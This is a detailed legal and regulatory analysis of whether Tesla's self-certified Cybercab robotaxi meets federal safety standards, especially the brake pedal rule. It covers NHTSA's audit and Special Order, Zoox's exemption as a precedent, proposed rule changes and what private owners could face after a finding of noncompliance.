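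Google asked NHTSA to treat this same paragraph as inapplicable, and NHTSA refused. It accepted Google's account of how the computer would stop the car, but held that the rule's "plain language" applied however well the car braked. The 2020 notice is perhaps worse for Tesla, because its purpose was to make certification easier for unusual designs, yet NHTSA used the brake pedal as its example of a requirement that a manufacturer could not avoid. It wrote that anyone who wanted to build a car without a foot control "must seek an exemption". In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing the rule to "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals", which implies that the existing rule requires them.

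Those statements also make it hard for Tesla to claim that it had no warning. Manufacturers are entitled to fair notice of what they must do, and in *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a recall over seat belt anchorages because the standard had not told Chrysler exactly how NHTSA would position the test equipment. Tesla could make the same argument about some of the less clear provisions, such as the wiper measurements, but NHTSA had published its answer on brake pedals years before Tesla certified the Cybercab.

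The argument about performance and design is not very promising either. The Safety Act gives companies 59 days to challenge a new standard in court, and the brake standard dates from 1995. A court might let Tesla raise the point as a defense if NHTSA tried to enforce the rule, but Tesla would be asking the court to disregard a requirement that carmakers have followed for decades.

Based on the public evidence, the Cybercab as configured to carry passengers probably does not comply with S5.3.1. This is an inference, because no court has ruled on the question, NHTSA has not announced a finding of noncompliance, and Tesla's confidential answer may contain facts that outsiders do not know. Good stopping distances would help Tesla argue that the car is safe, but they would not satisfy the requirement for a foot control.

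### Temporary controls

The Cybercab might be able to operate with a temporary brake pedal. NHTSA's opening document describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, the agency later asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls and whether Tesla had relied on them for certification. CarScoops cautions that the questions do not establish that Tesla did so. In principle, Tesla could connect a steering wheel and pedals to a finished car, certify it in that state, and disconnect them before the car carried anyone.

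Tesla may use temporary controls as test equipment. If it attached a steering wheel to test the stability control, and removing the wheel did not change the result, the test would be good evidence that the car meets FMVSS 126. The 2020 notice specifically allows tests that use "alternative ways of controlling the vehicle".

A temporary brake pedal is different because FMVSS 135 requires the pedal itself. Under section 30112, the car has to comply when Tesla sells it or puts it into service, and section 30115 refers to certifying it "at delivery". Fitting a pedal at the factory and removing it before then is not enough.

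Section 30122 of the Safety Act is a further obstacle. Under it, manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not knowingly "make inoperative" any device installed to comply with an applicable standard. For instance, a dealer may not disconnect a working airbag because a customer dislikes it. An exception applies if the business reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the device is inoperative, except for testing or similar purposes during maintenance or repair. Tesla could not rely on that exception for a Cybercab in passenger service.

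Tesla might answer that section 30122 protects only equipment required by an *applicable* standard, and that the brake pedal rule does not apply to the Cybercab. If so, Tesla could remove the pedal, but the pedal would not have helped make the car compliant. If Tesla instead relied on the pedal to comply, it would be admitting that the rule applies, and section 30122 would forbid removing the pedal. Temporary controls therefore do not make the certification valid unless Tesla can find another way to avoid section 30122's prohibition.

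Adding a steering wheel and pedals would also subject the Cybercab to other standards. The federal definition of manual driving controls covers a steering wheel or pedals positioned so that an occupant can use them. NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with such controls must meet all existing requirements, even if it can also drive itself. The Cybercab would then have a driver's seat, and Tesla would have to meet the rules that protect and inform a human driver. The car would need mirrors, hand controls for the lights and a brake pedal.

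Section 30122 does not list individual owners, so federal law generally allows them to remove safety equipment from their own cars. Tesla could in theory deliver a Cybercab with a detachable steering wheel and pedals and let the owner remove them. But the car would have to meet every driver-related standard on delivery, and Tesla has given no sign that it plans to include detachable controls.

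## Zoox's exemption and the proposed changes to federal rules

Like Tesla, Zoox began by certifying that its robotaxi met the federal standards, but NHTSA disagreed. Zoox eventually applied for an exemption and received it in July 2026, which makes its case the closest precedent for the Cybercab. Tesla is relying on its own certification while NHTSA rewrites the standards, but some of the changes the Cybercab needs most are among the furthest from being finished.

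### How a Part 555 exemption works

Under section 30113 of the Safety Act, NHTSA may temporarily exempt vehicles from a named safety standard, on terms it considers appropriate. Part 555 of the federal regulations sets out the procedure. The statutory text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, requires NHTSA to find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act, and that at least one of four grounds applies:

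- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as compliant ones.

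Tesla is too big for the hardship ground, which is open only to companies that made 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their most recent production year. It could apply on any of the other grounds, but the last one, which Zoox used, best fits a car without manual controls.

That ground concerns the safety of the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer can make up for a shortfall on one standard with better protection elsewhere. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* asks for a detailed comparison with a compliant car, any test results, and a description of safety features that no standard requires. For a car without a brake pedal, an obvious comparison is how quickly it stops.

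After receiving an application, NHTSA publishes a notice and puts the documents in a public file, except anything the company claims is confidential. It must let the public comment before it decides, and it must publish its reasons if it grants the exemption. If NHTSA denies the application, the company can apply again with new information or arguments.

An exemption lasts up to three years if granted on the hardship ground and up to two years on the others. The company can build exempt cars only during that period, but the cars can stay on the road afterward, subject to the exemption's terms for life. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption ends, it continues until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can also end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

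Every exempt car must carry a permanent label that names or describes the standards it is exempt from. NHTSA may also require the company to notify the first buyer in writing. A Cybercab buyer gets neither the label nor a notice, because Tesla has certified that the car complies with the standards.

### The limit of 2,500 vehicles

Unless it is granted on the hardship ground, an exemption can cover at most 2,500 vehicles "to be sold in the United States in any 12-month period". NHTSA also counts vehicles that the manufacturer leases out or operates commercially, so Tesla's own robotaxis would count toward the limit, leaving fewer vehicles for private buyers. This reading appears only in non-binding guidance, and a company that never sells its cars could dispute it, but a Cybercab sold to a private owner would count either way.

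Tesla's current fleet would probably fit within the limit. NHTSA estimated in September that its inquiry covered about 1,000 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Only 45 were registered in Texas just before the launch, and by December Tesla claimed to have more than 1,000 in the state. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how fast Tesla is building the car. But if the Texas fleet grew from 45 to 1,000 in three months and kept growing at that pace, Tesla would add about 3,800 cars in a year, roughly 50% more than an exemption allows.

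The "few" private sales planned for December would fit within the exemption's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. But Musk plans to build millions, and at that rate Tesla would need 400 years to sell the first million. This is probably the main reason Tesla has not applied for an exemption.

### Zoox's dispute with NHTSA

Zoox certified its robotaxi in July 2022 (Ashraf, 2026, *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*). NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification in March 2023 (*Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*). In a December 2024 report, the agency's inspectors identified multiple apparent noncompliances.

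Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) defended the company's certification as a good-faith and reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged that NHTSA read them as requiring certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors even in a car that only a computer can drive. It added that NHTSA had already accepted that such cars need no driver's seat and can do without at least some manual controls. In Zoox's view, this arguably made the remaining requirements ambiguous, and NHTSA could have settled the matter by issuing an interpretation. Zoox said NHTSA's position was that an exemption was the only option.

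This is bad for Tesla because, as recently as 2025, NHTSA rejected an argument much like the one Tesla is probably making, about a car that lacked the same controls. The account of NHTSA's position comes from Zoox, but it agrees with what the agency wrote to Google in 2016 and with its 2020 certification notice. No court has tested the argument, because Zoox applied for an exemption instead of suing.

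Zoox first applied for a demonstration exemption under a different section of the Safety Act, 30114. NHTSA can grant one for purposes such as research, demonstrations and racing. It doesn't have to invite public comment or find that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one, and the limit of 2,500 doesn't apply. Until April 2025, NHTSA had used this power only for imported vehicles. Zoox applied on 5 June 2025, and NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August. NHTSA described it as the program's first for American-built vehicles, and closed its inquiry into the certification.

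NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions in its letter granting the request. Zoox could carry members of the public but could not keep any fares. It had to stay on approved roads in Foster City, San Francisco and the Las Vegas area, and at first it could run no more than 50 cars at a time. It also had to cover or remove any statement that the cars met all federal standards, and warn passengers that they were riding in an exempt vehicle.

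Two of the conditions would be awkward for a privately owned car. Zoox could sell a car or hand it over to anyone else only on terms NHTSA authorized. It also had to keep staff ready to go to any stranded car and move it to a safe place. Tesla has not yet solved the problem of moving stranded cars for private owners.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after the demonstration exemption. NHTSA asked for more information, published its notice in the Federal Register in March 2026, and received 120 comments. It approved the application in late July 2026, a few days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire.

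NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting (FMVSS 103), wipers (104), lighting (108), rear visibility (111), brakes (135), interior impacts (201), window glass (205) and crash protection (208). The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years and may now charge fares, if state and local authorities agree. It had 105 vehicles when NHTSA granted the exemption.

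Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Reuters that the car's systems exceeded "the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026). He was comparing systems such as braking, and the finding of equal safety did not depend on how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the decision, in which NHTSA wrote that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system when deciding on an exemption.

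NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions instead. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main ones:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The cars may not run in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
- Zoox must report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and times when the automated system disengaged.
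- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.

Carrier Management reports that Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its cars run. NHTSA puts operating conditions like these in a separate document, the operational authorization, which it can revise without reopening the exemption. The agency can therefore let Zoox expand as the software improves, or restrict the company after a serious incident.

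NHTSA also changed Part 555 through an interim final rule, which an agency issues before considering public comments. Exemptions used to cover only vehicles built after NHTSA granted them, but they can now cover vehicles built earlier. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this lets companies bring demonstration vehicles into commercial service, as Zoox wanted to do.

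The change could also help Tesla, because NHTSA could now exempt Cybercabs that Tesla has already built. An exemption probably would not excuse sales made before it took effect, but this is an inference from the rule, which NHTSA has not applied to a car that is already privately owned.

### Selling an exempt car to the public

Carrier Management reports that Zoox "cannot sell any of the vehicles to the public". NHTSA's published summary of the exemption doesn't mention this ban, but it is believable because the demonstration exemption had a similar one and Zoox never planned to sell its cars. Zoox had told NHTSA that its vehicles would "remain in our direct control at all times", which it argued would let it fix any safety problem quickly and completely.

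The only earlier Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle went to Nuro, a delivery company, in 2020. Nuro's vehicle carried groceries and other goods but no people, and its top speed was 25 mph. NHTSA let Nuro build up to 5,000 over two years without the mirrors, windshield and rear camera that low-speed vehicles normally need. Nuro intended to own and run the fleet itself, but it is unclear whether NHTSA made this a binding condition. Either way, the case is weak evidence about private sales, because households have little use for a delivery robot.

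Axios' *Self-driving cars are getting their own rules* (2020) described such exemptions as a temporary fix until NHTSA could write new rules, which was expected to take years. Ford and General Motors also applied for exemptions, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), the main carmakers' association, urged NHTSA to approve both quickly. NHTSA granted neither, and Zoox became only the second company to receive an exemption for an automated vehicle.

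NHTSA chose to ban private sales as a condition of Zoox's exemption, but Part 555 doesn't require such a ban. The statute provides for notice to an exempt car's first buyer, and in July 2026 NHTSA wrote that these exemptions allow manufacturers to "produce and sell vehicles to consumers". Tesla could therefore ask for an exemption that covers private sales.

NHTSA would then have to work out how to enforce conditions on a car that Tesla no longer owns. The restrictions in Tesla's purchase agreement burden buyers, but they would let Tesla promise NHTSA much of what Zoox promised. Without them, NHTSA would have less reason to trust that its conditions would still work after a car changed owners.

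### The rules NHTSA is rewriting

An exemption may become unnecessary if NHTSA changes the standards. The table combines information from the agency's July notice and its announcement of the Zoox decision, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. "Driverless cars" here means cars with an automated driving system and no manual controls.

| FMVSS | Change for driverless cars | Stage at the end of July 2026 |
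|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | No gear display needed | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Neither standard would apply | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| 110, tire information | Label goes on the left side if there is no driver's side | Proposed 1 April 2026 |
| 135, brakes | No brake pedal needed, but the same stopping performance | Proposed 26 June 2026 |
| 108, lighting | No published text | Announced only |
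| 111, mirrors and rear visibility | No published text | Announced only |
| 101, controls and displays | No published text | Announced only |
| 126, stability control | No published text | Announced only |
| 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | No published text | Announced only |

In September, NHTSA counted eight rulemakings begun over the previous year, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. The July list, however, has nine entries when grouped this way.

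NHTSA has said that the existing standards stay in force in the meantime. It must consider the comments before issuing a final rule, which would take effect at least 180 days later unless the agency finds good cause for a different date. The 2022 rule on crash protection in driverless cars took two years from proposal to final rule. At that pace, the brake rule would not be final until mid-2028, though NHTSA's present leaders clearly want to move faster.

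By the end of July, NHTSA had not published a proposal on mirrors or light controls. A new Cybercab would therefore probably still fail to comply even if the agency finished the brake rule and adopted the other proposals in the table. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once all the changes are complete.

NHTSA is also working on its first standards for how well an automated system drives. It started work in March 2026, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data. Each standard must be objective and include a test that manufacturers can use to check their own cars, which is difficult for something as varied as city driving. Morrison expects to have the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

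The equipment rules are further along than the driving standards. If NHTSA finishes them first, companies will be able to sell cars that have no manual controls without an exemption or a federal test of how the cars drive, until the driving standards take effect. NHTSA would also lose the chance to impose conditions through an exemption, as it did with Zoox.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the limit of 2,500, because it is written into the statute. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed a version. A House subcommittee held another hearing in February 2020, on a draft federal framework for self-driving cars. Early in 2026, House Republicans reused the name SELF DRIVE Act for a draft that would have set the limit at 90,000.

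None of these efforts appears to have changed the law by early December 2026. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson thought that work in Congress on automated vehicles had stalled. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The same law firm describes a separate draft, the BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in May 2026. It would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to document a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The draft concerns federal motor carrier rules, which mostly govern heavy trucks and buses, so it would not cover a two-seat car in personal use.

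### Should Tesla need an exemption?

Most robotaxis on American roads comply with every federal safety standard and need no exemption. The Cybercab probably does need one as the standards are now written, at least from the brake pedal requirement.

The exemption process is largely public, which is a good reason to require it. Anyone can read most of Zoox's application and its answers to NHTSA's questions, and NHTSA had to explain its decision. Tesla has kept its whole answer confidential. A private buyer has more at stake than a taxi passenger, who can choose another ride. A label or notice describing what the car lacks would help the buyer.

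Cathy Chase, who leads the group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles were safe. Waymo's record is long enough to make this too sweeping a claim about the whole industry, but it is a fair worry about a car that had been carrying the public for three months. The conditions of Zoox's exemption, including monthly reports and restrictions on bad-weather driving, are sensible precautions during that period.

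But those precautions have little to do with the missing pedal. A Waymo robotaxi with an unused steering wheel needs no exemption, so none of Zoox's conditions apply to it, even though software drives both cars. If monthly reports and weather limits are necessary for safety, NHTSA should want them from every company that runs cars without human drivers. The agency already requires crash reports from these companies, whether or not they have an exemption. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems.

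The limit of 2,500 is also hard to defend on safety grounds. A car that is as safe as a compliant one does not become more dangerous when the company builds more. A low limit makes sense while nobody knows how a new design will perform, but even a company with a good record can only apply for renewal under the same limit.

Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla certify its own car because NHTSA has now said that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. He is right about the standards, but the missing brake pedal is a bigger legal problem for Tesla than how well its cameras and software drive. In the same decision, NHTSA treated a car without a brake pedal as needing an exemption, so the decision hurts Tesla more than it helps as a precedent.

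Tesla had time to apply for an exemption, although the process can be slow. Musk unveiled the Cybercab nearly 23 months before it entered service, and Zoox got its commercial exemption in 11 months. Sidley calls the application process "extensive and resource-intensive", and NHTSA has acknowledged that its exemptions, interpretations and rule changes have sometimes taken years. Tesla could have applied and kept arguing, as Zoox did, that its original certification was reasonable. It would then have had to accept the limit of 2,500 vehicles, and probably conditions on how its customers could use their cars.

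## NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab and what it could mean for owners

Tesla certified the Cybercab instead of seeking an exemption, so every sale depends on that certification being correct. NHTSA began examining the certification on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service, and does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December. The first private buyers may therefore get their cars while the inquiry is still open.

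### From the opening of the audit to Tesla's sworn answer

The inquiry is an audit query, numbered AQ26002. When NHTSA opened it, the agency estimated that about 1,000 vehicles were involved and gave "Public Information" as the prompt, so it seems not to have been responding to a crash or a complaint. In its announcement, NHTSA called the audit an enforcement action and explained that it investigates when certified vehicles "appear to not adhere" to the standards, which expresses a suspicion rather than a finding.

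A week later, NHTSA escalated from an audit query to a Special Order, which Lambert describes as a legal demand rather than a request. *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated 10 September, made 21 requests and gave Tesla until 30 September to answer them. A responsible Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched its records diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

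If Tesla fails to answer fully or truthfully, it faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. News reports mostly cited the maximum, but at the daily rate, penalties would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach it. If NHTSA counted each of the 21 requests as a separate violation, it would still take about eight months.

The order also warns of up to 15 years in prison for falsifying or withholding information. That penalty comes from section 30170 of the Safety Act, which applies only to people who intend to mislead NHTSA about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone. Lying to a federal agency is ordinarily punishable by up to five years in prison.

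According to Rivers, Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, until 25 November, but NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The answer was therefore due two weeks before Tesla invited private buyers to order the car. With the extension it wanted, Tesla could have taken orders before answering. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) noted a week before the deadline that NHTSA had announced no violation. Tesla then replied and claimed confidentiality for the whole file. No later step in the audit appears to be public.

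### What NHTSA asked

The table groups most of the requests by subject.

| Subject | Requests | What Tesla had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet and operations | 1–2 | Number of cars, automation level, a photograph of the certification label, operating areas and limits, plans to expand |
| Choice of standards | 3, 4, 10 | The standards Tesla certified to, how it chose them, and any passenger-car standard it considers inapplicable |
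| Temporary controls | 5–7 | Whether a person can drive the car with attached controls, whether the certification relied on them, and why removing them is lawful |
| Evidence | 8–9 | The tests, simulations or analyses behind each standard, and anything that points to noncompliance |
| Particular equipment | 11–17, 19 | Details of controls and warning lights, gear display, turn signals, mirrors, rear camera image and foot brake |

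According to Scott's *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (2026), the equipment on the list also includes the warning lights for electronic stability control. CarScoops reports that NHTSA also asked how the cars comply without an exemption.

Request 10 is probably the most important. Tesla must name any standard, or part of one, that NHTSA's rules apply to passenger cars but that Tesla thinks does not apply to the Cybercab. It must also say whether its certification depends on that claim. NHTSA anticipated Tesla's likely argument about rules written for human drivers. Together, Requests 8 and 10 require Tesla to show, for each standard, either how the car complies or why it need not.

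Request 9 covers evidence against Tesla, including tests the company considered invalid, so Tesla could not leave out a failed test by calling it a "non-test". In most of the equipment questions, NHTSA also asked whether the answer changes when temporary controls are attached. The replies should show whether Tesla certified the car in one condition and put it on the road in another.

CarScoops reports that NHTSA, in Request 19 of the order, reminds Tesla that no manufacturer can certify to the foot-control rule without a foot-operated service brake. This repeats the agency's earlier reading of the rule, so Tesla has to supply either a fact that outsiders have missed or a legal argument that the agency has so far rejected.

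### How much of Tesla's answer may become public

Under part 512 of the federal regulations, NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether material that a company marks confidential will be withheld from the public. The company must submit a complete copy, a public copy without the parts it wants withheld, and reasons for its claim. The material stays private until the chief counsel decides. If the decision goes against the company, it can ask for reconsideration or go to court to block the release.

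The test comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Many courts had previously required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, so the decision made claims like Tesla's easier to support. In 2016, however, Congress had told agencies to withhold documents only if they could reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. Agencies must also release any non-exempt part they can reasonably separate.

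Tesla's claim that the entire file is confidential looks too broad under these rules. NHTSA asked for a photograph of the certification label, which is on every Cybercab, and asked whether the car has mirrors, which any passenger can see. Tesla has a much stronger case for keeping its test data and simulations confidential.

A buyer would learn most from the list of standards that Tesla considers inapplicable, and from its reasons. Tesla's claim that this information is confidential is harder to judge. A legal argument is not ordinarily a trade secret, but Tesla has kept this one private, and it might be useful to a competitor planning a similar car. A buyer's need for the information is not part of the confidentiality test. NHTSA could reasonably release the list and withhold the engineering details behind it.

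Anyone can ask NHTSA for the file under the Freedom of Information Act. If NHTSA makes an initial decision that the car does not comply, the Safety Act also requires it to publish a notice and make the information behind the decision available, apart from protected trade secrets. Owners may therefore learn very little if NHTSA drops the matter.

### If NHTSA closes the audit

NHTSA could accept Tesla's explanation or close the audit without deciding the question. In either case, an owner could keep using the car as before. But closing the audit would not mean NHTSA had approved the car. NHTSA could return to the subject, and someone injured by a Cybercab could still try to prove in court that it failed a federal standard.

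ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) compares the audit with NHTSA's Zoox inquiry, which lasted 29 months and closed in 2025 when the agency granted Zoox an exemption. At the same pace, the Cybercab audit would end in February 2029, long after the first private deliveries.

An exemption would be a convenient way for NHTSA and Tesla to resolve the audit, since the agency can now exempt cars that a company has already built. NHTSA might instead finish rewriting its standards and not pursue cars built under the old ones. One of these outcomes seems more likely than a recall, because NHTSA wants to abolish the pedal requirement and its leaders favor driverless cars. This prediction is based on the agency's behavior so far, and a serious crash could change it.

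### If the car does not comply

Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can determine that a car does not comply with federal safety standards. A manufacturer that makes this determination must report it to NHTSA within five working days. If Tesla refuses to do so, NHTSA can make an initial decision that the cars do not comply, hear from Tesla and the public, and then issue a final decision ordering a recall. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, often under pressure from NHTSA.

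In early 2024, Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars under the brake standard because the lettering on some warning lights, including the brake warning light, was smaller than federal rules require. A noncompliance can therefore lead to a recall without anyone proving that it makes the car unsafe. Tesla fixed the lettering with a software update, but an update could not add a pedal to a Cybercab.

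A finding of noncompliance would first affect customers waiting for a Cybercab, because Tesla could no longer lawfully sell them one. A customer who has paid only a deposit has probably not bought the car yet, so would have to rely on the order agreement to get the deposit back.

### Repair, replacement or refund

Under section 30120 of the Safety Act, a manufacturer must remedy a noncompliant car free of charge. It can repair the car, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the purchase price "less a reasonable allowance for depreciation". If it chooses repair and does not fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, it must offer a replacement or a refund. A delay of more than 60 days after the owner brings the car in counts as evidence that the manufacturer has taken too long.

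Tesla could fit mirrors fairly easily, but adding a working brake pedal would make the rules for human drivers apply. Replacing the car would also be difficult, because every Cybercab would presumably have the same fault. Tesla might offer a Model Y instead, but a court or NHTSA would then have to decide whether a car that its owner must supervise is "reasonably equivalent" to one that drives itself. A buyer who cannot drive would have good reason to say it is not.

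If an owner returned the car for a refund after a year and Tesla deducted 10% for depreciation, a figure chosen only for illustration, the owner would get back $26,991 of the $29,990 price. By then the owner would also have paid $3,289 in subscription fees and about $1,874 in Texas sales tax. The Act mentions only the purchase price, so a refund under it probably would not include the fees, the tax, insurance or the cost of a home charger. State warranty or consumer protection law might cover some of these losses.

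Refunds on this scale are unusual, but NHTSA has obtained them. In a 2015 settlement over badly handled recalls, Fiat Chrysler agreed to buy back some pickup trucks whose steering or suspension it had not fixed. NHTSA would probably have to negotiate or order a similar buyback for the Cybercab, because a federal appeals court held in *Handy v. General Motors* (1975) that individuals cannot sue for violations of the Safety Act, and other courts have agreed. Owners can still sue Tesla under state law or petition NHTSA to act.

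### Using or reselling a car already bought

The ban on selling noncompliant vehicles no longer applies after the "first purchase" of a vehicle "in good faith other than for resale". An owner reselling a Cybercab could rely on this exception even if NHTSA had already decided that the car never complied. Later sellers, such as a used-car dealer, could also rely on it.

The Act does not define good faith. A buyer who relies on the manufacturer's label is probably acting in good faith even if they know about the audit, because an open audit does not establish that the car violates federal standards. Tesla's customers can hardly claim not to know about the audit, since news of it is easy to find. Someone who knew of a finding of noncompliance before buying would have a weaker case. No court appears to have decided whether someone who buys a car under audit is acting in good faith.

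The ban covers Tesla's original sale of a car, and the exception does not protect that sale. The exception would not help Tesla sell its old robotaxis either. No one has ever bought those cars, so a sale to a private customer would be the first purchase, and the car would have to comply.

Under federal law, owners could probably keep using their cars after a recall. NHTSA can warn people not to drive a recalled car, but the Safety Act gives it no general power to order private owners to stop driving it. Federal law also doesn't usually stop a private owner from selling a car with an outstanding recall.

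This protection is worth a lot to the owner of a conventional car but less to a Cybercab owner, because Tesla decides whether a Cybercab may drive. If the company switched off automated driving during a recall, whether from caution or as part of a settlement with NHTSA, the owner would still have lawful title to the car, but it could not move. The exception also does not override the purchase agreement's limits on resale, and few people would pay much for a recalled car that no one knew how to repair.

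### A petition to treat the fault as inconsequential

A manufacturer that decides its car does not comply with a federal safety standard can ask NHTSA, within 30 days, to excuse it from a recall on the grounds that the fault is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA invites comments before it decides. If it agrees, the manufacturer does not have to notify owners or fix their cars.

Most successful petitions concern problems like a misprinted label. Tesla would have an unusually good argument for a missing brake pedal, though it sounds far more serious, because NHTSA itself has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars like the Cybercab. That proposal suggests that NHTSA sees little danger in leaving the pedal out as long as the cars stop quickly enough. NHTSA might answer that a company that disagrees with a standard should ask for a new rule or an exemption before building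 the car.

A successful petition would let existing owners keep their cars, with no recall to depress the resale value. Tesla would gain less. When NHTSA grants these petitions, it normally limits its decision to vehicles that had already left the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer found the fault, and says that the ban on selling noncompliant vehicles still applies. Tesla would also have to give up its claim that the Cybercab complies, which is the basis of its plan to build the car without a production cap.

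NHTSA can take years to decide a petition. General Motors first filed one in 2016 over Takata airbag inflators in its trucks and SUVs, a defect case under the same provision. NHTSA denied it in November 2020, and GM had to recall 5.9 million vehicles.

### Penalties and a court challenge

Selling noncompliant vehicles carries the same maximum penalties as failing to answer the Special Order, except that each vehicle counts as a separate violation. For 1,000 Cybercabs, the maximum would be about $27.9 million. At about 5,000 cars, Tesla would reach the $139 million limit for a related series of violations. A company that planned to build millions of cars could treat that as a cost of doing business, so NHTSA's power to stop sales matters more than the fines.

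Tesla could argue that it took reasonable care and so should avoid the penalties, but NHTSA's published statements about brake pedals make this difficult. Tesla would pay any penalties to the government, not to owners.

If NHTSA ordered a recall, Tesla could refuse and fight the order in court. The Justice Department would ask a federal judge to enforce the recall or stop further sales, and the court would decide for itself whether the cars complied. Meanwhile, NHTSA could order Tesla to send owners a provisional notice explaining the dispute. Chrysler resisted a 1996 recall order in its seat belt case and won on appeal in 1998, so Cybercab owners could wait a couple of years for a final answer. Tesla would have weaker arguments than Chrysler did, at least on brakes, but a lawsuit would give NHTSA time to finish its new rules.

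### Speeding in school zones and other possible defects

The certification audit is about equipment. If the software drives badly, NHTSA has to use its separate power over safety defects.

NHTSA is already considering one complaint of this kind, petition DP26010, which it received on 23 September and opened for review on 9 October (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, drive too fast in school zones when the lower limit is in force, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA itself listed one complaint and no crashes or injuries. It put the number of vehicles at 1,000, the same figure it had used for Cybercabs alone in the audit, so both figures are probably rough estimates.

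Opening a petition only means that NHTSA will decide whether to investigate. The Safety Act gives the agency 120 days to decide, which would end on 21 January 2027, although it has often taken longer. Three videos are weak evidence of a general fault, but the allegation is worth checking because software that misreads a school-zone sign could repeat the mistake in every car that uses it.

The petition names robotaxis, not privately owned cars. If owners' Cybercabs run the same software, as seems likely, any recall would presumably include them. Tesla could correct the speeds with a software update, so such a recall would probably be much less trouble for an owner than one over the brake pedal. Until Tesla released the update, an owner who saw the car speeding past a school could do little except press the stop button.

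NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving in Tesla's other cars. In a letter to Tesla about traffic violations, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, which included allegations of cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes. Another inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and follows crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek. Neither inquiry is known to include the Cybercab. The visibility inquiry is more relevant to Cybercab owners because the Cybercab also depends on cameras. In a Model Y, a driver who notices that fog or glare is impairing the cameras can take over. If NHTSA found a fault in how the software handles such conditions, it would have good reason to ask whether the Cybercab has the same fault.

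### Who reports a crash to NHTSA

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline is five days after the company learns of a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital or sets off an airbag. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they cause more than $1,000 in property damage.

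Tesla's duty to report crashes does not depend on who owns the car. Tesla already reports crashes of customers' cars that were using its driver assistance, and it would have to do the same for a privately owned Cybercab. This order does not require the owner to report a crash, although state law may require a separate report to the police. Tesla should usually learn of a crash quickly because the subscription keeps the car connected to the company.

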